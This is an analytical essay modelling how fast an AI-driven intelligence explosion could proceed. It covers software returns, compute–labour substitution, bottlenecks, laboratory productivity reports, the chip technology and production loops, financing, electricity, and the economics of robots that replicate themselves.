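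An explosion can happen without a singularity and, on the looser definition, without r exceeding 1. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, each year would bring a decade of progress. Chan and colleagues treat self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for a software-driven explosion, but their calculation starts from today's pace and leaves out the initial jump when millions of AI researchers join a few thousand people. Suppose the jump makes progress ten times as fast, λ is 0.6 and β is 0.8, so r is 0.75. Efficiency that had been tripling every year would rise more than 300-fold in the first year, which is over five years of progress at the old pace. By the end of that year, progress would have slowed to about three times its pace before automation, and it would still be slowing.

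## What could stall the software loop, and what has been measured

Even with r above 1, any of four constraints could stall the software loop. Millions of AI researchers would have to share one company's chips and learn from whatever data exists. People would still have to do any task the AI could not, and everyone would have to wait for training runs to finish. Researchers have argued most about compute, and they also have the most evidence about it.

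### Experiments need compute

Most of the computing power in AI research goes into experiments, meaning training that does not directly shape a released model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its R&D compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs.

Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for 100 test runs a month, and AI multiplies its research staff by a thousand. Chips and researchers are substitutes if the extra researchers can make up for scarce test runs, for example by choosing better ideas or designing smaller tests. They are complements if nobody can trust an idea without a full test run. In that case, the laboratory would still test only 100 ideas a month, and most of the new researchers would be waiting for chips.

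Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Whitfill and Wu use a standard formula to combine research compute K and labour L into research effort F:

F = (γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and more labour can raise research effort without limit. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed stock of chips sets a ceiling. The table gives research effort as a multiple of its starting level when AI labour grows and compute does not. K and L both start at 1, and γ is 0.5.

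| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 1.998 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | none |

A value below 1 therefore rules out endless acceleration but not a large one-off gain. At 0.8, research effort can rise almost sixteenfold, while at 0.5 it can only double.

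The condition λ > β from the Jones equation is enough for acceleration only if σ is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, λ is multiplied by labour's weight, so equal weights for labour and compute halve r. If σ is below 1, acceleration requires a negative β, meaning that ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without any AI.

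The estimate of σ uses 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It is based on how the companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute and a company then uses 2% more compute per employee, σ is 2.

Measured this way, σ is 2.58, which makes chips and researchers strong substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then considered that experiments might need to grow along with frontier models to remain informative about them. They replaced the amount of research compute with the number of frontier-sized experiments it could run, which is research compute divided by training compute. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers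 add nothing without extra experiments.

In both calculations, the companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, but its price relative to wages moved in opposite directions. Per unit of calculation, compute became far cheaper, and the companies shifted spending towards it, as buyers do when one input can easily replace another. Per frontier-sized experiment, compute became more expensive, and its share of spending still grew, as happens when buyers can't replace an input.

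Neither result is secure. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for the same company and year implies nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs. A constant error would not affect σ, but a ratio that changed over time would. The estimate of −0.10 is especially sensitive to such a change, because the fixed ratio keeps the number of frontier experiments constant in the data.

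The estimate of 2.58 also has problems. Adding the size of training runs to the calculation changed σ, which should not have happened if only the amount of compute mattered. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but when they calculate compute prices differently, the estimate drops from 2.58 to 0.89, which indicates complements. Even so, with equal weights, a σ of 0.89 would let research effort rise roughly 300-fold before it reached the ceiling.

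The dispute is therefore about whether useful experiments must grow along with frontier training runs. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that, if they must, a software-driven explosion is not possible. More efficient algorithms would not solve the problem by themselves. Doubling an algorithm's efficiency lets a laboratory run twice as many experiments of the old size, but it also doubles the effective size of the frontier model those experiments have to match.

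Chan's paper, which Davidson co-wrote, lists several ways around a shortage of compute. Researchers might extrapolate better from small experiments, make experiments more efficient, switch to approaches that need less compute, or find improvements that need no experiments. Extrapolation looks the most promising, since developers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones. If a test at a thousandth of the frontier size were as informative as a full one, the same chips could run a thousand times as many tests, raising the limit that compute puts on progress. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage like this doesn't change the condition for an explosion, so AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

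*When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay from Anthropic, describes an experiment in which AI agents worked on an open problem in safety research, how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the performance gap between weak supervision and training on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute. However, the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

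The gains from better algorithms may also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), as reported by Cunningham and colleagues, estimated that pretraining efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Over five years, those rates would compound to almost 100-fold at frontier scale and less than eightfold at small scale.

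The usual models equate capability with effective compute, C = A × T, where T is training compute. Cunningham and colleagues offer an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 adds nothing more, whereas the usual formula would give 100,000. In this model, AI researchers might discover excellent algorithms and then wait years before they have enough chips to benefit from them.

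Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a reply, that companies may have found algorithms suited to large computers because they were buying larger computers. They had little reason to look for methods that make the best use of a fixed amount of compute. Academic laboratories, which have less compute, already do some of this work. An AI that had to improve itself on fixed hardware would look for such methods too, so we can't tell from past progress how much it would find.

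### Data, hard-to-automate tasks and long training runs

Language models have learned mostly from internet text and from examples by human experts. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for a system that is better at the task than they are.

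In mathematics and coding, developers have partly overcome the shortage of training data by letting models make their own attempts and learn from whether they succeed. This method suits AI research well, but in biology, finding out whether an attempt succeeded may take months and require a laboratory. A data shortage would therefore be more likely to limit an acceleration to fields where results can be checked quickly than to prevent it.

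Researchers disagree about how much past progress came from data. Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If so, part of the measured improvement in algorithms came from steps such as filtering poor text out of the training set, which Cunningham and colleagues think can provide only a one-time boost. They are more optimistic about data for post-training, since AI could help build the exercises on which models practise. Ho and colleagues (2024) attributed most algorithmic progress in language models to methods that get more out of the same data, which gives less reason to worry about a data shortage.

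Tasks that AI cannot do could also limit the speedup. If AI did 90% of the work in no time and the remaining 10% took as long as before, the whole job would go at most ten times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic reports that AI now produces so much code at the company that human review has become a bottleneck.

Anthropic's staff still have an advantage over AI in choosing which problems to work on and which results to trust. Anthropic argues that this may not slow progress much, because big new ideas arrive years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It estimates that setting direction makes up a single-digit percentage of the work. If the share were 5%, Amdahl's law would allow up to a twentyfold speedup, provided people could set direction equally well for twenty times as many projects.

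The bottleneck can also lie in the algorithms. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any compute, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", an acceleration that ends when the easy improvements run out. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, code that uses chips at 50% of their capacity can at most double in speed on the same chips.

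In a METR experiment, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup, according to interviews with contributors. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off once spending reached the low thousands of dollars. The agents' cost curve comes from a single run, so the result is suggestive at best.

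Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that fast enough automation can produce an explosion despite such bottlenecks. But the result assumes that hardware research is automated as well as software research, so it doesn't establish whether the software loop alone could produce one. They also note that nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate.

Finally, a frontier training run can take three months or more. An explosion lasting 3 to 12 months would leave time for only one to four such runs in succession. Developers can partly get around this by repeatedly improving the same model through post-training, or by using better algorithms to shorten the runs. Tripling efficiency would shorten a three-month run to one month, but only if the developer settles for a model no more capable than the last. Chan and colleagues don't know how far either approach can go. If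 training runs set a minimum time between AI generations, Ord's argument rules out a singularity but not very fast growth.

### How strong the loop is now

AI already does part of the research, so the strength of the loop is partly an empirical matter. For the period before full automation, Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration is:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

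They put the return to research at about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and treat each point as the same proportional gain. The score rises by about 4.5 points each time training compute doubles, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 6.5. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, though findings by Gundlach and colleagues cast doubt on this.

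With these two values, the effect of capability on research effort must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each additional point on the index must make research more than about 15% more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

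No study has measured this effect directly, and Cunningham and colleagues give only a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, AI had no clearly positive effect on engineers' productivity, and one well-known trial found that it slowed them down. By 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain, which works out to about 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. The product of the three numbers is then a little under 0.6, well short of 1.

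Small changes in the inputs can reverse the conclusion, as the same formula shows.

| Assumption | Return to research | Effect of one point | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold gain, spread evenly | 1 | 0.087 | 0.6 |
| Twofold gain, spread evenly | 1 | 0.043 | 0.3 |
| Fourfold gain, and algorithms improve tenfold a year | 2.1 | 0.087 | 1.2 |
| Gain of 1.5-fold over the first ten points, reaching fourfold over the last six | 1 | 0.163 | 1.1 |

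The last row matters most for the near future. An average over more than a year can hide a recent increase, and Cunningham and colleagues think each point probably adds more than it used to. A loop with an average strength of 0.6 could therefore already have passed 1.

Other considerations lower the estimate. The fourfold figure comes from people's own impressions, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also concerns Claude Mythos Preview, not the Opus model whose score they use. It measures how much faster people do their own tasks, but research also depends on chips, whose supply doesn't grow when people work faster. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times.

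Another method gives a more sceptical result. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, the effect of capability on research effort equals γ times the share of R&D spending that goes to running AI researchers, where γ is how much a gain in capability is worth compared with running more copies. Older studies imply that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, companies would have to spend about half of their R&D budgets on running AI researchers to reach the threshold. At 0.15, even the whole budget would not quite be enough. Cunningham and colleagues think the actual share is probably still low, but have no public data on it. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share of R&D spending may not stay low for long.

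Two of the paper's authors write in a note for METR that the calibration is "very loose" and a first draft. They don't find any of the evidence for bottlenecks overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

To improve the evidence, Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how much compute they use to train their models, how fast their algorithms improve, and how they divide R&D spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI. They would also like to know what share of technical advances comes from AI. The ideal evidence on how capability affects research effort would be a randomised trial that gives some researchers a more capable model than others. To learn whether chips and researchers are substitutes, a company could randomly vary how much labour and compute its teams receive, though that would be expensive.

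### What the laboratories report

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, all self-reported. Besides AI's share of its code, it reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says productivity almost certainly rose by less than that. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, has guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very little value.

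The fourfold gain comes from a poll of 130 research staff in March 2026. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, but considers a severalfold gain plausible for many of its technical staff.

Tests with a measurable outcome show faster improvement. Anthropic measures how much each new model can speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the code is to begin with, so the 52-fold result doesn't mean that real training runs became 52 times as fast.

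The evidence on research judgement is more mixed. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a person had chosen an unhelpful direction, and asked models to propose the next step. An AI judge that could see how each session had turned out preferred the proposal from the best November 2025 model to the person's choice in 51% of cases, and preferred Mythos Preview's in 64%. But in another 127 moments, when the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is therefore evidence that the models improved, but it doesn't show that their judgement is better than people's.

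The claim that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D comes from an index the company introduced in September. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, at which AI finds a problem and then develops, tests and deploys a solution without people. "Leads" is AL4, at which AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI at least collaborates on over 90% of the work, but Anthropic found no area in which it works fully autonomously.

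Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to assess AI's work carries risk. A share of tasks is also hard to convert into a speedup. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

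Anthropic has estimated that AI would have to raise productivity roughly ten times as much as it observed to double the overall pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this estimate because ten times a fourfold gain would be fortyfold, and researchers working 40 times as fast should much more than double the pace of progress. Redwood guesses that about a fivefold acceleration would be enough. On that view, a genuine fourfold gain would already have brought Anthropic close to doubling its pace, which is a reason to doubt that the gain was genuine. The disagreement is about how much faster research goes when people work faster but have the same amount of compute.

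OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) reports that this means agents can handle well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This ratio doesn't measure the value of the agents' work, so it doesn't show that each researcher gained the equivalent of three colleagues. The figures are again the company's own. OpenAI doesn't claim to have closed the loop, and it acknowledges that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely (Fortune, 2026).

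If the loop were already strong, AI capabilities should be improving faster than before. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, appeared around the same time. AI wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code even in early 2025, so automated research probably did not cause the change.

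Anthropic's own version of the index shows a later jump. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026), growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8 if the trend breaks at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it breaks at Claude Opus 4.6, the next model in the series. The large gap between these estimates suggests that they depend heavily on a single model, Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview was much larger than its predecessors, extra compute could explain the jump even if AI systems did none of the research.

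Ramez Naam, a technology writer, is sceptical that an intelligence explosion has begun. He converted Anthropic's score for Mythos Preview to the scale of Epoch's public index and found a less impressive jump. He used Claude for the conversion, and most of the other scores on his graph match the published ones, but at least one older model's does not. In *Where's the 'Intelligence Explosion'?* (2026), he also reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Even if he is right, OpenAI could be handing more and more routine work to its agents, because that doesn't require progress on the hardest tasks.

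Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a newer test from outside the laboratories. In November 2026, the institute tried Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for employees, not even the two models with the highest scores on its capabilities index. Epoch's work is not the same as building frontier models, but the result is a reason for caution about the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, which uses this index to measure capability, because a model can gain several points without a matching gain in usefulness to researchers.

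## The chip loops: better chips and more of them

If a shortage of compute holds back the software loop, the pace of a takeoff depends on how quickly the world adds computing power. Engineers can design better chips, and factories can make more of them. AI could speed up both, but they involve different work, so Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats them as separate loops.

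In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA, which designs AI chips; TSMC, which manufactures them; and ASML, which builds the machines that print circuits onto silicon. This loop needs no additional factories.

For now, the chip production loop depends on companies spending their revenue from AI on more chips. Later, robots could mine the materials and build and run the factories.

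Most of today's growth in AI computing power comes from higher spending on chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that chips have historically delivered about 30% more computing power per dollar each year. At that rate, spending would have to grow roughly 1.9-fold a year to account for the rest.

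### Returns to semiconductor research

The best-known evidence on returns to research comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. 80,000 Hours cites its findings that research effort on semiconductors has risen 18-fold since 1971 and that the number of transistors on a chip rose about a million-fold between 1971 and 2011. That is about 20 doublings in 40 years, the steady pace known as Moore's law. Keeping that pace took 18 times the effort, so each unit of effort now adds about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate as it did in 1971.

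A feedback loop depends on the total gain from each doubling of effort. Bloom and his co-authors estimate that β, which measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, is 0.4 for productivity in the semiconductor industry. With λ set to 1, the returns to research effort are 1/0.4, or 2.5. Each doubling of effort then brings 2.5 doublings of productivity, which is an increase of a little over 5.6 times (2^2.5).

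Other measures of progress give higher returns. Forethought finds that computing power per dollar doubles about five times, a 32-fold gain, for each doubling of research inputs. Transistor counts give a similar return of 4.8, since they doubled 20 times while research effort rose 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings. Both returns are well above 1 and above the central estimate of 1.2 for software.

These returns are lower if only the contribution of thinking is counted. Past research budgets also paid for equipment and materials, whereas AI in the chip technology loop contributes only thinking. If thinking accounts for half of the effect of research, returns of 2.5 fall to 1.25 and returns of 5 fall to 2.5. Returns of 2.5 would drop below 1 if thinking's share were under 40%, and returns of 5 would do so if it were under 20%. Some of the past gain also came from economies of scale, and returns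 should shrink as chips approach physical limits. Forethought still expects returns to thinking above 1, and gives the chip technology loop about a 65% chance of accelerating by itself.

Forethought estimates that chips could become about 100 times better within the current approach, and a million times better if they get close to Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that physics allows for an ordinary computing operation. A million-fold improvement would match the rise in transistor counts from 1971 to 2011.

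AI may also take longer to learn this work than to learn AI research. Much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside companies that don't build AI models, and many experiments have to happen in the physical world.

### Solomonoff's loop and the delays that break it

Solomonoff's model represents the chip technology loop without delays. In it, AI doubles the speed of its own computers in two years, then in one, then in half a year. The tenth doubling takes about a day and a half and leaves the computers 1,024 times as fast as at the start. Ord describes a later version by the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which progress doesn't have to be exponential. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, the design times still add up to a finite period. If it is only n times as fast, they take 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 … years, and the total grows without limit.

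Solomonoff assumed that every doubling takes the same amount of research. With diminishing returns, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Here λ is 1 if thinking is the only input that matters and 0.5 if it accounts for half of the effect. The table covers the case where AI does all the research, new chips replace old ones instantly and the first doubling takes two years.

| β | λ | Returns to research effort | Length of each doubling relative to the last | All doublings fit into |
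|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | no diminishing returns | 50% | 4 years |
| 0.2 | 1 | 5 | 57% | 4.7 years |
| 0.4 | 1 | 2.5 | 66% | 5.9 years |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 81% | 10.7 years |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 93% | 30 years |

Returns above 1 are a weak guide to the speed of progress. The estimate from Bloom's team delays Solomonoff's singularity by only about two years if progress depends on thinking alone, but by 26 years if thinking contributes half.

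Manufacturing delays are a bigger problem for the model. According to Forethought, fitting a new process into existing factories takes months, printing a stock of new chips takes many months, and building factories takes years. The effect of these delays depends on the kind of improvement. A factory can often start printing a new NVIDIA design right away, but an improvement to ASML's machines helps only after the new machines are built and installed.

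A better chip design takes time to raise total computing power because most chips in use are of the old design. Suppose the world has 100 units of computing power and made half of them in the past year, roughly the share 80,000 Hours gives. If the same factories switch to a design that is twice as good, they add 100 units in the next year instead of 50. The total reaches 200 instead of 150, so doubling the quality of new chips makes total computing power only a third higher than it would have been with the old design.

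Suppose that every doubling in Solomonoff's model also requires six months of manufacturing. The doublings then take 2.5 years, 1.5, 1, 0.75 and so on, but never less than six months. After ten years there have been 12 doublings, and computers are about 4,000 times as fast, compared with 32 times under Moore's law. A fixed delay rules out a singularity here too, but growth can still be far faster than anything in the industry's history. Better AI might also shorten the delay.

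### Why more compute could pay for itself

The chip production loop keeps going only if new chips earn enough to pay for more chips. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a chip that costs $2 an hour to run and might earn $20 or even $200 an hour by doing the work of a human professional. At those margins, companies would buy as many chips as they could get. But the margins may shrink as the number of chips grows.

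In *Train once, deploy many* (Epoch AI, 2025), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argue that if an AI company's compute doubles, its output should more than double, because it can run twice as many copies of its model and also train a better one. The company trains a model once and can then run any number of copies, whereas every human worker needs a separate education.

Let T be the compute that trains a model and I the compute that runs it, which engineers call inference. Erdil and Besiroglu make two assumptions:

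- With the same model, doubling I doubles output, because twice as many copies are at work.
- Developers can trade training for inference. If they divide T by some number x, they can keep output the same by multiplying I by x^c.

The trade is possible because a model with less training can catch up by reasoning at greater length, or by making many attempts and keeping the best. If x is set equal to T, a model with training T and inference I produces as much as a model with training 1 and inference I × T^c. It follows that

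output ∝ I × T^c

Doubling all compute doubles both I and T, and multiplies output by 2^(1+c). Erdil and Besiroglu think c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. Output quadruples if c is 1 and rises 2.8-fold if c is 0.5.

The trade-off between training and inference usually works only over a few orders of magnitude. That is enough for the argument, since a company that expands both together never has to trade very far in either direction. But increasing returns can't continue forever, because producing a word of text takes some minimum amount of calculation, and for any given task more training eventually stops helping.

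Erdil and Besiroglu also describe a simple economy in which AI manufactures the chips itself. K is the stock of chips, and a share q of it does training:

dK/dt ∝ (1−q) × K × T^c

dT/dt = q × K

Each time K doubles, T also doubles and the growth rate of K is multiplied by 2^c, so growth is faster than exponential. The model assumes that chips never wear out, that all output goes into making more chips, and that nothing else is scarce, so it describes a tendency but is useless as a forecast.

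### Falling prices and competition

The argument is about output, but developers need revenue to buy chips, and revenue also depends on price, which Erdil and Besiroglu deliberately set aside. If output quadruples, revenue doubles if the price halves, but doesn't grow if the price falls by three-quarters. For revenue to more than double when compute doubles, a 1% price cut has to raise sales by more than 2% if c is 1, and by more than 3% if c is 0.5. Demand for few products is that responsive, but AI might be an exception because it can do such varied work.

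Demand has held up so far. AI performance has become much cheaper, but people use so much more of it that total spending keeps rising. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls this a Jevons paradox, in which making a resource cheaper to use increases its total consumption. The hourly price of renting an AI chip even rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and that spring.

Company figures allow a rough comparison of growth in revenue and computing power. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's revenue had grown 3.4-fold a year since passing $1 billion, so revenue rose 1.8-fold for each doubling of compute. Epoch AI also reports that Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year. If each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year, Anthropic's computing power has been growing about fivefold a year. Its revenue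 grew sevenfold a year from July 2025 to early 2026, or about 2.3-fold for each doubling of compute. 80,000 Hours finds that revenue grew slightly faster than compute across the leading companies as a group.

These ratios probably overstate the effect of compute alone. Algorithms improved during the same years, and many customers were using AI for the first time. Anthropic may also have won business from OpenAI, which adds nothing to the industry's total revenue. The figures are consistent with increasing returns but don't establish them.

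Competition could push prices down further. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) compares the best available model with a "meek" one trained on a fixed budget. It assumes that hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and that algorithms also improve, so the fixed budget buys more each year. Because extra compute brings diminishing returns at the top, the gap between the two models eventually shrinks, according to a summary by MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026). If cheap models become nearly as good, customers have little reason to pay for expensive ones, and the leading developers lose revenue they were counting on to buy more chips.

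This research measures the gap in training loss, which is a measure of how well a model predicts its data. A small difference in loss might still determine whether a model can finish a valuable job. 80,000 Hours expects a handful of leading companies to keep charging high prices as long as progress stays rapid. The production loop therefore depends partly on the progress it is meant to finance.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, revenue alone would accelerate progress, even if AI contributed nothing to algorithms, under one condition. The effect of AI capabilities on revenue, multiplied by the combined effect of extra training compute and data on capabilities, must exceed 1. They have little direct evidence on how capabilities affect revenue, partly because AI companies capture only a small share of the value they create. Investors also fund much of today's spending because they expect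 future revenue, so the loop depends on predicted revenue as well as actual sales.

### Chips, money and power in 2026

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million NVIDIA H100s, a chip used as a common unit. Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million of these were in operation and that the total stock had tripled within the year. The total computing power of new chips now doubles every nine months, which is slower than in 2023, when it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown since then, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

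Better chips and more chips both add computing power. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom increased its shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google uses, by about 65%. The combined computing power of those shipments doubled because the newer chips were also more powerful. Total calculations per second may understate the growth in capacity to run AI agents. An index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips rose 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity rose 2.6-fold.

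Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. This spending takes up most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies that lead the construction. Axios reported in April that even this was not enough to meet demand.

Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. At that rate, it would spend close to $40 billion a year, most of its annualised revenue in May.

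Borrowing lets companies build before the revenue arrives. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt to an expansion that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. About $34.5 billion of the debt is for TPU systems, and Broadcom has agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of that if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charge 5.75% on most of the debt that Broadcom backs and 8.5% on the part it doesn't, though the 5.75% debt is also repaid first.

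Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. But Broadcom, the guarantor, profits from the sale of the chips, so a fall in AI demand would hurt it and the borrower at the same time.

Electricity supply is a physical limit on the chip loops. OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts of capacity in 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, and the company expects more than 10 gigawatts in 2027. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while its *AI data centers* finds that the record for electrical capacity has doubled every ten months. The difference is due to chips becoming more efficient, but they aren't improving fast enough to stop electricity use from rising. 80,000 Hours estimates that AI data centres account for about 1% of electricity use. If their use doubled every year, it would exceed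 all of today's generation after seven years.

Some delays are getting shorter. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, needed about three months to install new hardware in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year. A new chip factory still takes years to build. Local opposition is slowing data centre construction in the United States, where developers cancelled at least 20 projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report in *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

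### How long the growth can last

Leading AI companies can increase their compute faster than the chip industry increases its output for a while, by taking a larger share of that output. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15 to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. In a hypothetical from Epoch AI, they start from 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, which would give them about 80% within five years. If the world's stock grew only 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, they would have all of it in about three and a half years.

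From then on, they could grow no faster than the industry, and the industry would need a rising share of the world economy. The table is based on spending of $1 trillion in 2027, taken as 1% of world output, and a 30% annual increase in chips' computing power per dollar. Ordinary economic growth of about 3% a year would barely change the figures.

| Yearly growth in new compute | Yearly growth in spending | Share of world output in 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
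|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3.1-fold | 3% | 9% | 29% | 90% |
| 2.5-fold | 1.9-fold | 2% | 4% | 7% | 14% |
| 1.3-fold | none | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The fourfold pace would require about a tenth of world output by 2029, and the industry's present pace would require as much by about 2031. Cunningham and colleagues describe this danger as "running out of GDP". Epoch AI thinks fourfold growth can continue only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

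Progress wouldn't stop if spending levelled off. Suppose new compute has been growing 2.5-fold a year, spending then stays flat, and no chips wear out. The total stock would still grow by about 80% in the first year, 57% in the second and 47% in the third. Companies could also keep improving their algorithms. But compute at the leading companies has grown fourfold a year, or about twentyfold in just over two years, whereas 80,000 Hours estimates that falling chip prices alone would take about ten years to make training 20 times cheaper.

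For the production loop to continue beyond that point, AI has to enlarge the economy that pays for the chips. AI that can do only cognitive work may not enlarge it enough. 80,000 Hours imagines a world where everybody already has a hundred PhDs checking every small decision, so one more chip would earn less than it costs to make.

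## Robots that build robots, and the tasks that might hold growth back

If AI could also run capable robots, it would not face the limit on purely cognitive work, because the robots could build factories, power plants and more robots. This would be new, since economies so far have been able to reinvest output in more machines but not in more workers.

If a country doubles its machines and buildings but keeps the same workforce, output rises by only 23% in a standard growth model that gives capital a weight of 0.3 and labour a weight of 0.7. If the workforce doubled too, output would double, because a second set of factories with a second set of workers produces as much as the first. Economists call this constant returns to scale. Today's economy can't grow this way, as 80,000 Hours explains, because nobody can manufacture the second set of workers. Robots that can replace people would remove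 that limit, because factories could make more of them.

### When a robot pays for its successors

Imagine a robot that costs $50,000, earns $40,000 a year after running costs and lasts five years. The owner spends half of the earnings on new robots. With 100 of them, the owner earns $4 million a year and spends $2 million on 40 new robots, while about 20 old ones wear out. The fleet grows to 120, or by 20%, and at that rate it doubles in about 3.8 years. In general:

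yearly growth = (share reinvested × yearly earnings / price) − (1 / lifetime in years)

| Case | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 20% | 3.8 years |
| Robots last ten years | 30% | 2.6 years |
| Robots cost $25,000 | 60% | 1.5 years |
| Owner reinvests everything | 60% | 1.5 years |
| Robots earn only $20,000 | none | never |

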